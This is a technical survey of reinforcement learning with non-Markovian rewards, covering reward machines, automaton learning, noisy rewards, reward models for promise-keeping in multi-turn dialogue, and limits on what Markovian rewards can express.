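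The extra updates also take computing time. A single office task took 2.5 seconds with ordinary Q-learning and 11.9 with reuse. For the ten tasks with moving balls, the time rose from 3.1 to 23.4 hours. The extra computation is worthwhile when experience is hard to collect, as with a physical robot, but not when a simulator can generate it easily.

### Learning the environment only once

Q-learning estimates how much each action is worth without modeling the environment. Trapasso and colleagues' algorithm, QR-Max, builds an explicit model. It counts where each move leads, uses the same counts for every internal state of the reward machine, and learns the machine's transitions separately. Until the agent has tried a move often enough, the algorithm treats it as leading to the highest possible return, which gives the agent a reason to try it.

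In their experiments, "often enough" meant 39 tries for a move in the environment. One observation is enough for a transition of the machine, because it always responds to the same input in the same way. If $m$ is the number of tries per move, the number of observations that the agent needs is at most about

$$|S||A|m + |S||U| \quad \text{instead of} \quad |S||U||A|m.$$

For an office of 108 squares with four moves and a machine with five internal states, that is 17,388 instead of 84,240.

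Trapasso and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy is close to optimal at all but a limited number of steps, and that this number grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This is consistent with the impossibility result for goals such as "eventually $h$" because QR-Max discounts future rewards.

They then counted how many steps each method needed before its policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best one. The table gives averages over ten runs. R-Max is an older algorithm that learns the environment from scratch for each internal state.

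| Map | QR-Max | QR-Max with the machine's rules given | R-Max | Q-learning with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 grid | 14,483 | 4,150 | 49,759 | 162,040 |
| 12 × 9 office | 24,222 | 3,125 | 272,080 | 225,140 |
| 15 × 15 maze | 20,150 | 5,630 | 82,000 | 9,910,340 |

The maze has two coffee machines. Delivering coffee from the nearer one earns a reward of 1, and delivering it from the farther one earns 1,000. Q-learning agents kept going to the nearer machine for millions of steps. QR-Max avoided this problem because it treats each part of the maze as promising until the agent has been there.

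A version for continuous environments groups similar states and treats each group as one state. It came close to the best policy in about 50 episodes, while a standard neural-network method needed more than 500. The proof applies to this version only if the states in each group are similar enough.

### When the agent has to remember for itself

In all these experiments, the agent is told the machine's internal state. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, studied agents that see only part of their environment and have to keep their own memory in a neural network. They trained six kinds of network, one of them without memory, on three tasks:

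- In the hidden-path task, the agent has to find an invisible path to a goal, and every wrong step sends it back to the start.
- In the cue task, it sees an object, walks down a corridor and has to choose the matching object at a junction.
- In the recall task, it is shown ten symbols and has to repeat them in reverse order.

Some agents also received a bonus for seeing new things. The table shows how often two of the networks succeeded, averaged over ten runs. LSTM is an older and widely used design, and GatedDeltaNet is a newer one.

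| Task | LSTM, no bonus | LSTM, bonus | GatedDeltaNet, no bonus | GatedDeltaNet, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden path | 14% | 17% | 17% | 63% |
| Cue | 50% | 98% | 76% | 97% |
| Recall | 91% | 93% | 33% | 31% |

On the hidden path, the bonus helped only networks that could remember what they found. In the cue task, where guessing gives 50%, it brought weak networks up to the level of strong ones. In the recall task it made almost no difference, because the symbols appear whatever the agent does.

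Malegaonkar and colleagues explain the pattern by what a reward machine for each task has to store. For the hidden path, the machine needs only one internal state, since the agent earns 1 for reaching a visible goal and nothing otherwise, but the agent still needs to remember the path to get there. For the cue task, the machine stores which of two objects the agent saw, and for the recall task it stores the whole sequence. So when the agent cannot see everything, a record just large enough to determine the reward can be far too small to guide the agent's actions.

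Changing the reward on the hidden path supported this explanation. RetNet, another of the newer networks, succeeded 16% of the time without a bonus and 75% of the time when the agent also earned 0.1 for each step of progress along the path. When the agent instead earned a little, about as often, for returning to squares it already knew, success fell to 7%. A small penalty for leaving the path did not change the best policy, but every network's success rate fell to zero because the agents stayed on safe squares and never reached the goal. Either of the two bonuses in the study brought RetNet back to about 55%.

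The theorem explains why the bonus made no difference to recall, but it doesn't explain the contrast between the other two tasks. The evidence for that contrast is experimental, and the experiments used only one learning algorithm.

### What a reward machine can express

A reward machine of the general kind, which outputs reward functions, can express any Markovian reward with a single internal state. It can express a non-Markovian reward as long as the designer can sort all possible histories into finitely many groups, each described by a regular expression, so that the same next step earns the same reward after every history in a group.

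Regular expressions allow sequence, choice and repetition, so a reward machine can require an agent to get coffee and mail in either order, reward it for patrolling endlessly, or end the task when something breaks. It can also give different rewards for different achievements.

A reward machine cannot count without a limit. Suppose an assistant borrows identical cups and should earn a reward whenever it returns the last one it owes. Take any machine with $n$ internal states, and consider the $n+1$ histories in which the assistant has borrowed 1, 2, and so on up to $n+1$ cups. Since there are more histories than states, two of them, with $i < j$ cups borrowed, must leave the machine in the same state. If the assistant then returns $i$ cups in each case, the machine goes through the same states and gives the same rewards both times, although every cup is back in the first case and $j - i$ are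 still missing in the second.

This argument holds only if the number of cups the assistant can owe is unlimited. If the assistant can never owe more than 20, a machine with 21 internal states can keep count. The argument also fails if the environment state already shows how many cups are missing, for example through a shelf with a visible gap for each cup, because the machine then does not need to count them.

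### The work that the labels do

A simple reward machine responds only to labels, so it treats any two steps with the same labels alike. Parac and colleagues formally require the labels to keep enough information from the history to determine the reward. This is easy in the office grid, because the designer has marked the coffee machines on the map. A physical robot needs a detector that recognizes coffee, and an assistant meant to keep its promises needs one that recognizes when it has made a promise. The detector may be a large neural network even when the reward machine has only two or three states.

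*Reward Machines* assumes that the detectors never make mistakes, and concedes that this is often unrealistic. One mistake can have lasting effects. If the detector misses the coffee, the machine stays in $u_0$ and gives no reward when the agent reaches the office.

Parac and colleagues deal with this by having the agent keep a probability for each internal state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 10% chance that the agent had just picked up coffee, and the detector reports that it did. The detector reports coffee in 90% of the cases where there is some and in 5% of the cases where there is none. The probability that the machine should now be in $u_1$ is then

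$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

The agent acts on these probabilities instead of a single internal state. In tests, agents that also had to learn the machine from noisy labels did about as well as agents with handwritten machines, and better than agents that relied on a neural network's memory.

Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, remove the separate labelling function. They object that the function must be general enough for many tasks and specific enough for each one, and that most standard test environments do not supply labels. If no label marks a particular square, a simple reward machine cannot reward the agent for reaching it. In a symbolic reward machine, each transition has a condition on the environment state itself, such as "$x$ is at least 2 and less than 3". An agent can learn with this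 machine by the same reuse of experience, and Krug and Neider prove that the learning method converges under the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning.

They tested it on an office grid of 15 by 11 squares. In one task, the agent earns a reward of 1 for visiting one inner office, 2 for then visiting another, and 10 for returning to the start. With the same random seeds, symbolic and ordinary reward machines gave identical results, as expected when each condition picks out the same squares as a label. Both reached the maximum score on the grid. In continuous versions of the environment, which require neural networks, both did well but fell short of the maximum. A neural network that received the last 100 observations instead of a machine did much worse.

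This saves the designer from writing a separate program for the labels, but somebody still has to state the conditions or let the agent infer them from experience. That is easy when the state consists of a few meaningful numbers, such as coordinates. But no short inequality over the pixels of a camera image can test whether a cup contains coffee, and none over the text of a conversation can test whether somebody has made a promise. The conditions also apply only to the state the agent reaches, not to its action. If making a promise doesn't change that state, the designer has to add the promise to the state before any condition can refer to it.

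## Can an agent learn which parts of the past matter?

In the cases so far, a designer knew the reward and wrote the record by hand, or at least wrote the formula that produces it. An agent that joins someone else's task sees only its own actions and the rewards it received, so it has to work out which past events affected those rewards.

An agent's main clue that the past matters is a reward conflict, which *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) defines as two steps with the same state, action and next state but different rewards. Suppose the assistant earns 11 for giving the book to Ben on one day and 6 on another, in scenes that look alike. If chance plays no part, something earlier must explain the difference, and the agent has to split one state into two. The conflict doesn't show which difference between the two days to base the split on. On the day it earned 6, the assistant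 had promised the book to Ana, but it was also a Tuesday and Ana wore a red shirt. The agent needs more histories to rule out the Tuesday and the shirt.

### Learning an automaton by asking questions

L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, chooses the further histories systematically. Gaon and Brafman combined it with Q-learning. L* builds a finite automaton that picks out the histories ending in a special reward or penalty. It needs answers to two kinds of question. A membership question is whether a given history ends in that reward or penalty. An equivalence question is whether the current automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the answer must include a history it gets wrong.

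Suppose an assistant lends out a book that always comes back. Three things can happen: it promises to keep the book for Ana (*p*), Ana releases it from the promise (*r*), or it lends the book to Ben (*b*). Each loan to Ben brings a reward of −5 if the assistant has made a promise from which Ana has not released it. The assistant does not know this rule.

L* keeps a list of histories, one for each state of the automaton, and a list of continuations that serve as tests. Two histories count as equivalent if every test gives the same result after both. At first each list contains only the empty sequence. No single event brings a penalty, so all histories look equivalent, and the first automaton has one state and predicts no penalties.

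The assistant acts on this until it lends the book to Ben after a promise and loses 5, which makes the history *pb* a counterexample. L* finds the mistake by replacing the beginning of the history with one that the automaton treats as equivalent. Replacing *p* with the empty history leaves only *b*, which brings no penalty. So *p* must lead to a new state, which the test *b* distinguishes from the starting state.

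| History | Penalty now? | Penalty if a loan to Ben follows? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | no | no | 1 |
| *p* | no | yes | 2 |
| *r* | no | no | 1 |
| *b* | no | no | 1 |
| *pp* | no | yes | 2 |
| *pr* | no | no | 1 |
| *pb* | yes | yes | 3 |

The history *pb* matches neither of the other rows, so it becomes a third state. Each way of continuing it leads back to one of the three states, and the automaton is complete and correct. In state 1 no promise stands, in state 2 one does, and in state 3 the assistant has just broken one. (A reward machine needs only two states, because it can apply the penalty as it reads the loan.) The learner had labels for promises and releases, but it learned on its own that a release cancels a promise.

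Angluin's algorithm assumes a teacher who answers its questions, but an agent in the world has no teacher. To answer a membership question, Gaon and Brafman's agent tries to produce the history in question. This can take many attempts, since the assistant cannot make Ana release it from a promise. After a fixed number of failures, their program records the history as unrewarded, which can be wrong. Suppose rain is a fourth event, and it never rains between a promise and a loan while the assistant is trying. The program then records no penalty for "promise, rain, loan", and the automaton treats rain as cancelling promises. For an equivalence question, the program looks for a contradiction among its stored histories. If it finds none, the agent carries on until one turns up.

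Meanwhile, the agent runs Q-learning on pairs of environment state and automaton state. Whenever the automaton changes, the program replays the stored histories through the new one to rebuild the estimates. Gaon and Brafman prove that the agent's policy converges to the best one if a finite automaton can describe the reward and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The proof assumes that every question eventually gets a correct answer, so it does not cover a program that gives up on a question.

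They also tried EDSM, which needs no questions. It arranges the recorded histories in a tree and merges branches, as long as no merge puts a rewarded and an unrewarded history in the same state. One wrong merge early on can make all the later ones wrong too.

The better method depended on how easily the agent could produce a chosen history. In one test the agent picked among several levers and earned a reward only for a particular sequence, such as lever 3 twice and then lever 2. It could produce any sequence at will, and L* did much better than EDSM. Ordinary Q-learning settled on a single lever and earned nothing.

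In the other test, a robot moved around a 5 by 5 grid, and its moves went the intended way only 60% of the time. One reward was for picking fruit after cleaning up every stain. Using R-max, the method that learns a model of the environment, EDSM came close to the best policy after about 8 million steps, compared with 2 million for an agent that already had the automaton. L* made no real progress in 25 million steps, because the robot could rarely reproduce the histories L* needed. When the reward was for picking fruit straight after two moves to the right, L* succeeded after about 10 million steps and EDSM got stuck. When both rewards applied, no learner found the best policy.

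### Mistakes that experience never corrects

Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, reduced the number of steps needed to answer the questions. Their agent knows the transition probabilities and can return to the start at any time, so a program can compute the plan that produces a requested sequence in the fewest steps on average. Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, had already tested a simpler version on a treasure hunt. That version learned the correct machine in every trial, after an average of 244 to 341 attempts at answering questions. In the later paper, learning the machine for a robot that delivers mail and doughnuts took 6,060 membership questions and 152 counterexamples. The learned machine was smaller than the handwritten one, which had two pairs of states that could be merged.

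Rens and colleagues also prove that an agent following the best plan for its current machine will either earn the long-run average that the machine predicts or meet a counterexample. The agent can therefore keep a wrong machine forever, as long as its behaviour never exposes the error. Suppose the assistant wrongly concludes that a promise to Ana still binds after she has released it. It keeps lending her the book and earning 10, as it expects. It never lends the book to Ben after a release, so it never discovers that it could have earned 11.

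Their remedy is to ask an expert what average reward the agent should be able to reach. If the machine predicts a lower average, the agent acts at random until it finds a counterexample. This works only if the expert's figure is higher than the average an incomplete machine predicts.

Hyde and Santos ran into a similar problem. In their version of the coffee-and-mail delivery task, the agent can collect the two items in either order. Some of their learners found one order, stuck to it, and ended up with fewer states than the others.

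The method needs no labels. It collects histories that contain reward conflicts and searches for the smallest reward machine that resolves them all, starting with two states. The coffee task took about 4 such histories and a tenth of a second of solving time, while patrolling four rooms in order took 44 histories and more than three hours.

The timing of rewards made a large difference too. In one of their tasks an agent cooks, eats and leaves, and longer cooking brings a larger penalty but makes a better meal. When each step had its own reward, the solver needed about 6 histories and 4.4 seconds. When the agent received the same total only on leaving, it needed 22 histories and 1,103 seconds. With washing-up added, the solver took 154 seconds with stepwise rewards and found no solution within 100,000 seconds when the reward came only at the end. An early reward marks the event that matters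 later, and without it the learner has to search the whole history. An assistant that heard about its broken promises only in a yearly review would have the same difficulty.

### When rewards are noisy

All these methods assume that the same history always earns the same reward. If identical histories earn 11 one day and 10.8 the next, no machine with fixed rewards fits both. If no history ever repeats exactly, some machine will fit, but only by adding states for each random fluctuation. Gaon and Brafman recognized that a reward that varies by chance looks much like one that depends on a hidden past.

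Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, expand a conference paper from 2022. In a stochastic reward machine, each transition has a probability distribution over rewards in place of a single number. The learner knows a limit $\epsilon$ on the noise, as one might for a sensor with a stated tolerance. A machine fits a history if every observed reward $r_i$ is close enough to the mean $\mu_i$ that the machine predicts:

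$$|r_i - \mu_i| \le \epsilon.$$

When a history breaks this condition, the learner first tries to shift the means without changing the states. If no shift works, a constraint solver looks for a machine with one state, then two, and so on, until it finds a machine that fits every history that has broken the condition so far. The learner then sets each transition's mean halfway between the smallest and largest rewards it has seen on that transition.

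A loan to Ben might earn 11.3 without a promise and 6.2 with one. With $\epsilon = 1$, no single mean is within 1 of both rewards, so the solver has to add a state for the promise. Small fluctuations around 11 need no extra state.

The method fails if the noise in one reward can hide another reward completely. Suppose a loan to Ben without a promise earns anything from 6 to 16, and a loan after a promise always earns 7. The limit is now 5, and every reward is within 5 of 11, so a machine with no record of promises fits all the data, even though breaking a promise lowers the reward by 4 on average. Corazza and colleagues assume that such cases don't occur, and prove under that assumption that the learner converges to a machine with the correct mean rewards and to the best policy.

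They tested it in a simulated mine, where an agent fetches equipment, digs up gold or platinum and sells it at a fluctuating price. Over ten runs, their method reached the best policy sooner than one that replayed each troublesome history 20 times and averaged the rewards. An older method for noise-free rewards kept building larger machines until it ran out of time. In a farming task, the averaging method also got stuck, because it needed five samples of a history and the same history rarely came up again. Without noise, all three methods did equally well.

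Labels can be noisy too. Parac and colleagues handle this by assigning each recorded history a penalty, which is added if a candidate machine fails to explain that history. The learner minimizes the machine's length plus its total penalties, so it can leave a doubtful history unexplained if explaining it would make the machine too complicated. With promises, the learner may mistake a rare but real exception for a noisy label.

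### Why separate scores miss a kept promise

An assistant that talks to people usually has no environment that gives it rewards of 11 or 6. Developers instead train a reward model, a neural network that predicts how people would judge the assistant's behaviour, and use its scores as rewards. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) point out that earlier work usually treats a judgment of a whole run as the sum of separate scores for its steps.

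*Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (2025) rewards a dialogue with a weighted sum of scores for its turns. If each score depends only on its own turn, the sum can't reward keeping a promise, for the same reason that no reward on the present scene could favour Ana after a promise and Ben otherwise. The sum includes a score for making the promise, but that score is the same whoever later gets the book, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Giving later turns more weight doesn't help either. The sum can reward a kept promise only if the last turn's score can depend on earlier turns.

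Early and colleagues allow this by adding a hidden state $h$, which a network updates at each step:

$$G = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t).$$

Here $G$ is the judgment of the whole run. The network has only these totals from which to learn the step rewards $R$ and the rule $\delta$ for updating its record. In the experiments, the record was two numbers. The table shows the mean squared error in predicting $G$ for a network that scores steps separately and for the hidden-state design that did best overall. The errors are comparable only within a row.

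| Task | The reward depends on | Separate scores | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | whether 50 steps have passed | 130.8 | 0.6 |
| Moving | where a moving target is by now | 22.2 | 5.3 |
| Key | whether the agent picked up a key | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Charger | how long the agent charged | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Lunar lander | time already spent on the landing pad | 2.3 | 0.5 |

In the task with the key, which most resembles a promise, the network's record fell into separate groups for runs with and without the key. The method was also robust to bad labels. On nearly every measure, Early and colleagues had to swap at least 30% of the labels before it performed as badly as separate scoring did with perfect labels.

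A program supplied all the labels, though. Early and colleagues note that with human judges, the hidden state may be in the judge, whose mood or memory of the last few moments affects the score. A network trained on people's totals would learn the effects of mood and recent memory along with those of promises, and we couldn't tell from the totals alone which of these effects the judges would defend on reflection.

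### Judging replies and judging conversations

Reward models for language models usually take more than a single reply as input. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raters normally give their preferences only on the last prompt of a conversation, and developers can turn one long conversation into many training prompts. If the prompt includes the earlier turns, a reward model can learn to prefer the reply that keeps a promise. But raters compare two replies to the same conversation, so they never compare a conversation in which the assistant made a promise and broke it with one in which it sensibly made none.

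*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) describes how to train on comparisons of whole conversations. A judge picks one of two finished conversations but gives no feedback on individual turns, so the method has to estimate how much each reply contributed to the outcome. The paper implements only the single-turn case. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) objects that collecting comparisons of long conversations is often impractical, and reduces the problem to single-turn training.

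*SDPO* (2025) takes a middle course by training on segments of several turns. It argues that training needs to adjust not only the first reply at which a good and a bad conversation diverge, but also the later replies. If that holds for promises, an assistant that has learned when to make them still needs training to keep them.

The measured gains vary. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, reports that a 7-billion-parameter model went from 77.5% to 83.9% on a set of school mathematics problems after training on multi-turn preferences. *AIR* (2025) made a smaller change, adding earlier turns as context for comparisons of replies. This raised the score on the second turn of a standard chat test by 0.7 but did not improve scores on single-turn tests. Neither result is much evidence about promises, since a model can solve a mathematics problem or answer a follow-up question well without honouring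 a commitment.

The source of the preferences also matters. *TurnWise* (2026) creates multi-turn training data for an open model, Olmo 3 7B, by treating replies from a stronger model, such as GPT-4.1, as preferred and replies from a weaker one, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, as rejected. This is much cheaper than asking people. But a model can learn promise-keeping from such data only to the extent that the stronger model keeps its promises more often than the weaker one.

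### Is the promise missing or ignored?

A reward model's score may fail to reflect a promise for either of two reasons. The promise may be missing from the model's input, perhaps because the assistant made it in an earlier session or because a program truncated the conversation. More training data cannot fix this, because the model receives the same input whether or not there was a promise. Or the promise may be in the input but have no effect on the score, which a longer input cannot fix.

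A simple test starts with four scores. Let $r(P, A)$ be the model's score for giving the book to Ana after a promise, let $N$ stand for a conversation with no promise, and let $B$ stand for giving the book to Ben. Then compute

$$D = \big[r(P,A) - r(P,B)\big] - \big[r(N,A) - r(N,B)\big].$$

With the book's figures and a penalty of 5, this is $(10 - 6) - (10 - 11) = 5$, the penalty itself. Both faults give $D = 0$. To tell them apart, a tester can check the input for the promise and then add a plain reminder of it just before the reply. If $D$ stays at zero, the model gives promises no weight. If $D$ rises, the model does give them weight but either never received this one or failed to pick it out of a long conversation.

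The conversation without a promise should mention Ana just as often. Otherwise, the model may favour her only because she is mentioned more. Adding a release from the promise should bring $D$ back to zero.

A model can lose track of a fact in a long conversation. *Enhancing the Preference Extractor in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on full dialogues with models fine-tuned on the latest turn plus a short record of the user's earlier preferences. The models trained with the short record did significantly better. The paper's explanation is that a model that has to track preferences over many turns often settles on a poor solution. The models were extracting preferences rather than scoring replies, but keeping track of a promise made forty turns earlier presents a similar difficulty.

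### Promises that are never put to the test

Even a model that can use the promise has to learn from its data that promises matter. Most promises provide no evidence of this, because the assistant would have done what it promised anyway. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 judged conversations contain a promise, and that only 4 of those are cases where another act would have been better without the promise. The other 9,996 judgments can be explained equally well whether or not the record includes promises. A model that ignores promises gets at most 4 judgments wrong, or 0.04%, so ordinary training would do little to correct it.

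A learner that weighs those four cases properly can still learn from them. If judges make independent mistakes one time in ten, each verdict for the promised act is nine times as likely when promises matter to them as when they don't. Four such verdicts together give a likelihood ratio of $9^4$, or 6,561 to 1.

The data may not show when a promise ends, though. If Ana remembered the promise in all four cases, the data fit both Narveson's view that a promise stops mattering once the promisee no longer cares and Hart's view that it stands until she gives it up. Preferring small machines doesn't help choose between the views, because each needs one state for "promise" and one for "no promise", and they differ only in which state the machine moves to when Ana forgets.

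*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* shows how much data would be enough in a related problem, where the learner sees an agent's choices but not its rewards. If the agent chooses differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must lead to different internal states. For an environment with $|S|$ states and a machine with at most $u$ internal states, histories of up to $|S|u^2$ steps are sufficient. With 108 squares and two internal states, that is 432 steps. But the learner must know how the agent would choose after every history up to that length, including those in which Ana forgets the promise or releases the agent from it, and everyday conversations will not cover them all.

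However, someone can write the missing cases. Gaon and Brafman's robot failed with L* because it had to act out each history to get an answer. A judge can read a conversation in which Ana has forgotten the promise and say who should get the book, so membership questions take far less work to answer. The answers will still depend on the judge. If half the judges side with Narveson and half with Hart, a learner that treats their disagreement as noise will give a forgotten promise about half the usual weight, which neither group believes is right.

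## Which objectives does an enlarged state still fail to express?

The equivalence theorem, which Adalat and Belardinelli prove again for their monitors, assumes that a reward on histories is already given. A designer may have an objective but no such reward, and some objectives can't be expressed as a reward on histories.

Reinforcement learning usually assumes the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If that is right, keeping promises is such a goal too, and the designer only has to find the right reward and the right state.

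### Approving a set of policies

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined the hypothesis for Markovian rewards on a fixed set of states. In their setup, a designer describes a task by listing the acceptable policies, ranking policies, or ranking histories of a given length. A reward expresses a list if all the policies on it have the same expected return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one. They proved that each of the three kinds of task includes some that no Markovian reward can express.

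One small example covers all three kinds. It has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies use each action in exactly one state. To give it a story, suppose an assistant lends out a book every Saturday and every Sunday, and Ana and Ben are supposed to take turns. The state is only the day of the weekend. Write $V_{AB}$ for the expected return from lending to Ana on Saturdays and Ben on Sundays, and so on for the other three policies. Each return is the sum of a Saturday part and a Sunday part, so

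$$V_{AB} + V_{BA} = V_{AA} + V_{BB},$$

because both sides contain the same four parts. If the designer makes the two acceptable policies on the left equally good and better than anything else, the equation is false. If they are merely as good as any policy, the two on the right must be just as good.

A Markovian reward can't express "always move in the same direction" on a grid, for a similar reason. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain the general problem in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*. A Markovian reward determines which actions are best in each state separately, so any policy that mixes the actions of two best policies is also a best policy.

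Such cases are common. Abel and colleagues drew random lists of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some lists had no suitable reward. The more the acceptable policies differed, the fewer lists had a suitable reward. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, so a designer can check in advance.

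A record of earlier actions solves the problem of taking turns. If Sunday's state also shows who had the book on Saturday, the designer can give a reward of 1 on Sunday for lending it to the other person. Every policy that takes turns then earns the maximum, and no other policy does. This changes the task slightly, because an assistant that tosses a coin each Saturday to decide who goes first also earns the maximum, and it was not on the original list. To exclude it, the designer would have to record who went first on the first weekend.

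Recording the earlier answer doesn't help when the two choices belong to different possible histories. Suppose there is only one loan, and chance decides whether Ana or Ben asks for the book. The designer wants the assistant to treat them alike, so it may lend to whoever asks or refuse whoever asks. There are again four policies, two of them acceptable, and the same equation rules out a suitable reward. The assistant answers only one person, so there is no earlier answer to record, and whether it treats them alike depends on what it would have said to the other.

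Abel and colleagues give another example, in which the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state the agent never reaches. The two policies produce identical histories, so no reward can separate them. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) exclude such tasks by assuming that a goal is a preference about histories, so two policies that produce the same histories with the same probabilities are equally good.

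### Which axioms can a record help to satisfy?

Bowling and colleagues consider preferences between lotteries, which assign probabilities to finite histories. They prove that a Markovian reward can represent such preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
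| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good |
| Transitivity | If $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $B$ as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$ |
| Independence | Mixing $A$ and $B$ with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better |
| Continuity | If $B$ ranks between $A$ and $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$ |
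| Temporal indifference | Putting the same step $t$ before $A$ and before $B$ multiplies the difference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ from 0 to 1 |

The first four are enough to give every history $h$ a score $u(h)$, such that better lotteries have higher average scores. The designer can then pay the agent for each step by the change in the score, as a judge could for a vaccination campaign. This reward may depend on the whole history. Temporal indifference is what makes it Markovian. In terms of scores, the axiom is

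$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big],$$

where $t \cdot A$ means step $t$ followed by $A$. Since $\gamma(t)$ is never negative, an earlier step can shrink the difference between two continuations but cannot reverse it.

A promise does reverse the preference, since Ana should get the book if it was promised to her and Ben should get it otherwise. Adding the promise to the state solves this, because giving Ana a promised book and giving her an unpromised one are then different steps. Taking turns violates the axiom in the same way. Bowling and colleagues credit *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) with a simple construction of states that fixes the violation.

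A record can help satisfy only one of the five axioms, temporal indifference. The other four apply to preferences between lotteries over complete histories. Those preferences can already depend on anything in a record, because the record is computed from the history.

Continuity, for example, fails if a designer would not accept even a tiny risk of a broken promise for any gain in usefulness. A large penalty only approximates this preference. With a penalty of 1,000, a one in 10,000 chance of a breach lowers the expected reward by 0.1, so the assistant will take that risk for one more unit of usefulness, no matter how many of its past promises it remembers.

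### Failures that a richer record repairs

Attitudes to risk often violate only temporal indifference. Suppose a designer values a final total by its square root, so that each further unit counts for less. The agent has to choose between a certain 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. If it has earned nothing so far, the certain 5 is worth $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ and the gamble $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{11} \approx 1.66$. If it has already earned 100, the comparison is

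$$\sqrt{105} \approx 10.25 \quad \text{against} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\sqrt{100} + \sqrt{111}\big) \approx 10.27,$$

and the gamble is slightly better. A Markovian reward can't favour the certain 5 in one case and the gamble in the other if the state is the same in both.

Skalse and Abate prove a more general result about two Markovian rewards that share the same states, actions and discount factor, where the discount factor is at least 0.5. If the two rewards rank all infinite histories in the same order, their returns can differ only by a constant and a change of scale. So a designer cannot turn returns into their square roots or logarithms by choosing a different reward on the same states. The theorem covers every conceivable history, including those that a particular environment rules out. Skalse and Abate note that the designer can transform the returns at will in a tree-shaped environment,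 where only one path leads to each state and the state therefore already records the past.

Elsewhere, the designer can add the return so far, $G$, to the state and again use the change in the score as the reward. Without discounting, each reward $r$ becomes $\sqrt{G + r} - \sqrt{G}$. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) proves that an agent with a fixed number of steps needs to know only the present state, the time and the return so far for any objective that depends only on the probabilities of the possible final totals.

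Objectives with different discount factors need a different record. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted sums.

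| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers every day, so it keeps playing and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that, under some plausible conditions, a Markovian reward on the original states cannot in general combine objectives with different discount factors. One condition is that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions should match tomorrow's preferences. Another is that if two options are equally good under every objective, they should be equally good under the combination.

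The remedy is to store each objective's current weight and multiply it by that objective's discount factor at every step. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Another day of play before starting work is now worth $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 3 = 2.68$. Starting work at once is worth $0.9 \times 3 = 2.70$, so the agent keeps to its plan.

The stored weights make the agent consistent, but Pitis doubts that an agent should always be consistent. With stored weights, the agent's preferences at the first step determine everything it does, so if each step stands for a generation, later generations have to carry out the wishes of the first. Pitis suggests letting the old weights fade gradually. The mathematics doesn't determine how fast they should fade, because that depends on what the agent ought to value.

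### Objectives about the whole range of outcomes

Lepel and Barakat's theorem concerns what an agent has to remember, so it doesn't show that a reward on the enlarged state can express the objective. They study cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model in which people overestimate small probabilities. In their smallest example, the agent chooses once between a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky one that gives 1.5 or 0 with equal probability. The model weights a 10% chance as if it were 50%. Always playing safe is worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth about 1.08. Taking the risk with probability 0.2 is worth about 1.19, which is more than either.

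No ordinary reward can make a mixture better than the best of its parts, because the mixture's expected reward is the average of theirs. Adding a record of the past to the state doesn't help, since nothing has happened before the choice. Skalse and Abate mention the same limit in rock, paper, scissors, where no Markovian reward makes playing each move with equal probability the only best policy.

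A penalty on variance is harder to classify. In a task described by Bowling and colleagues, chance first gives the agent 0 or 1, and the agent then takes 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy is to take the opposite of what chance gave, so that the total is always 1. They say that a larger state overcomes the problem. A larger state does make that policy available, and a designer could reward a total of 1.

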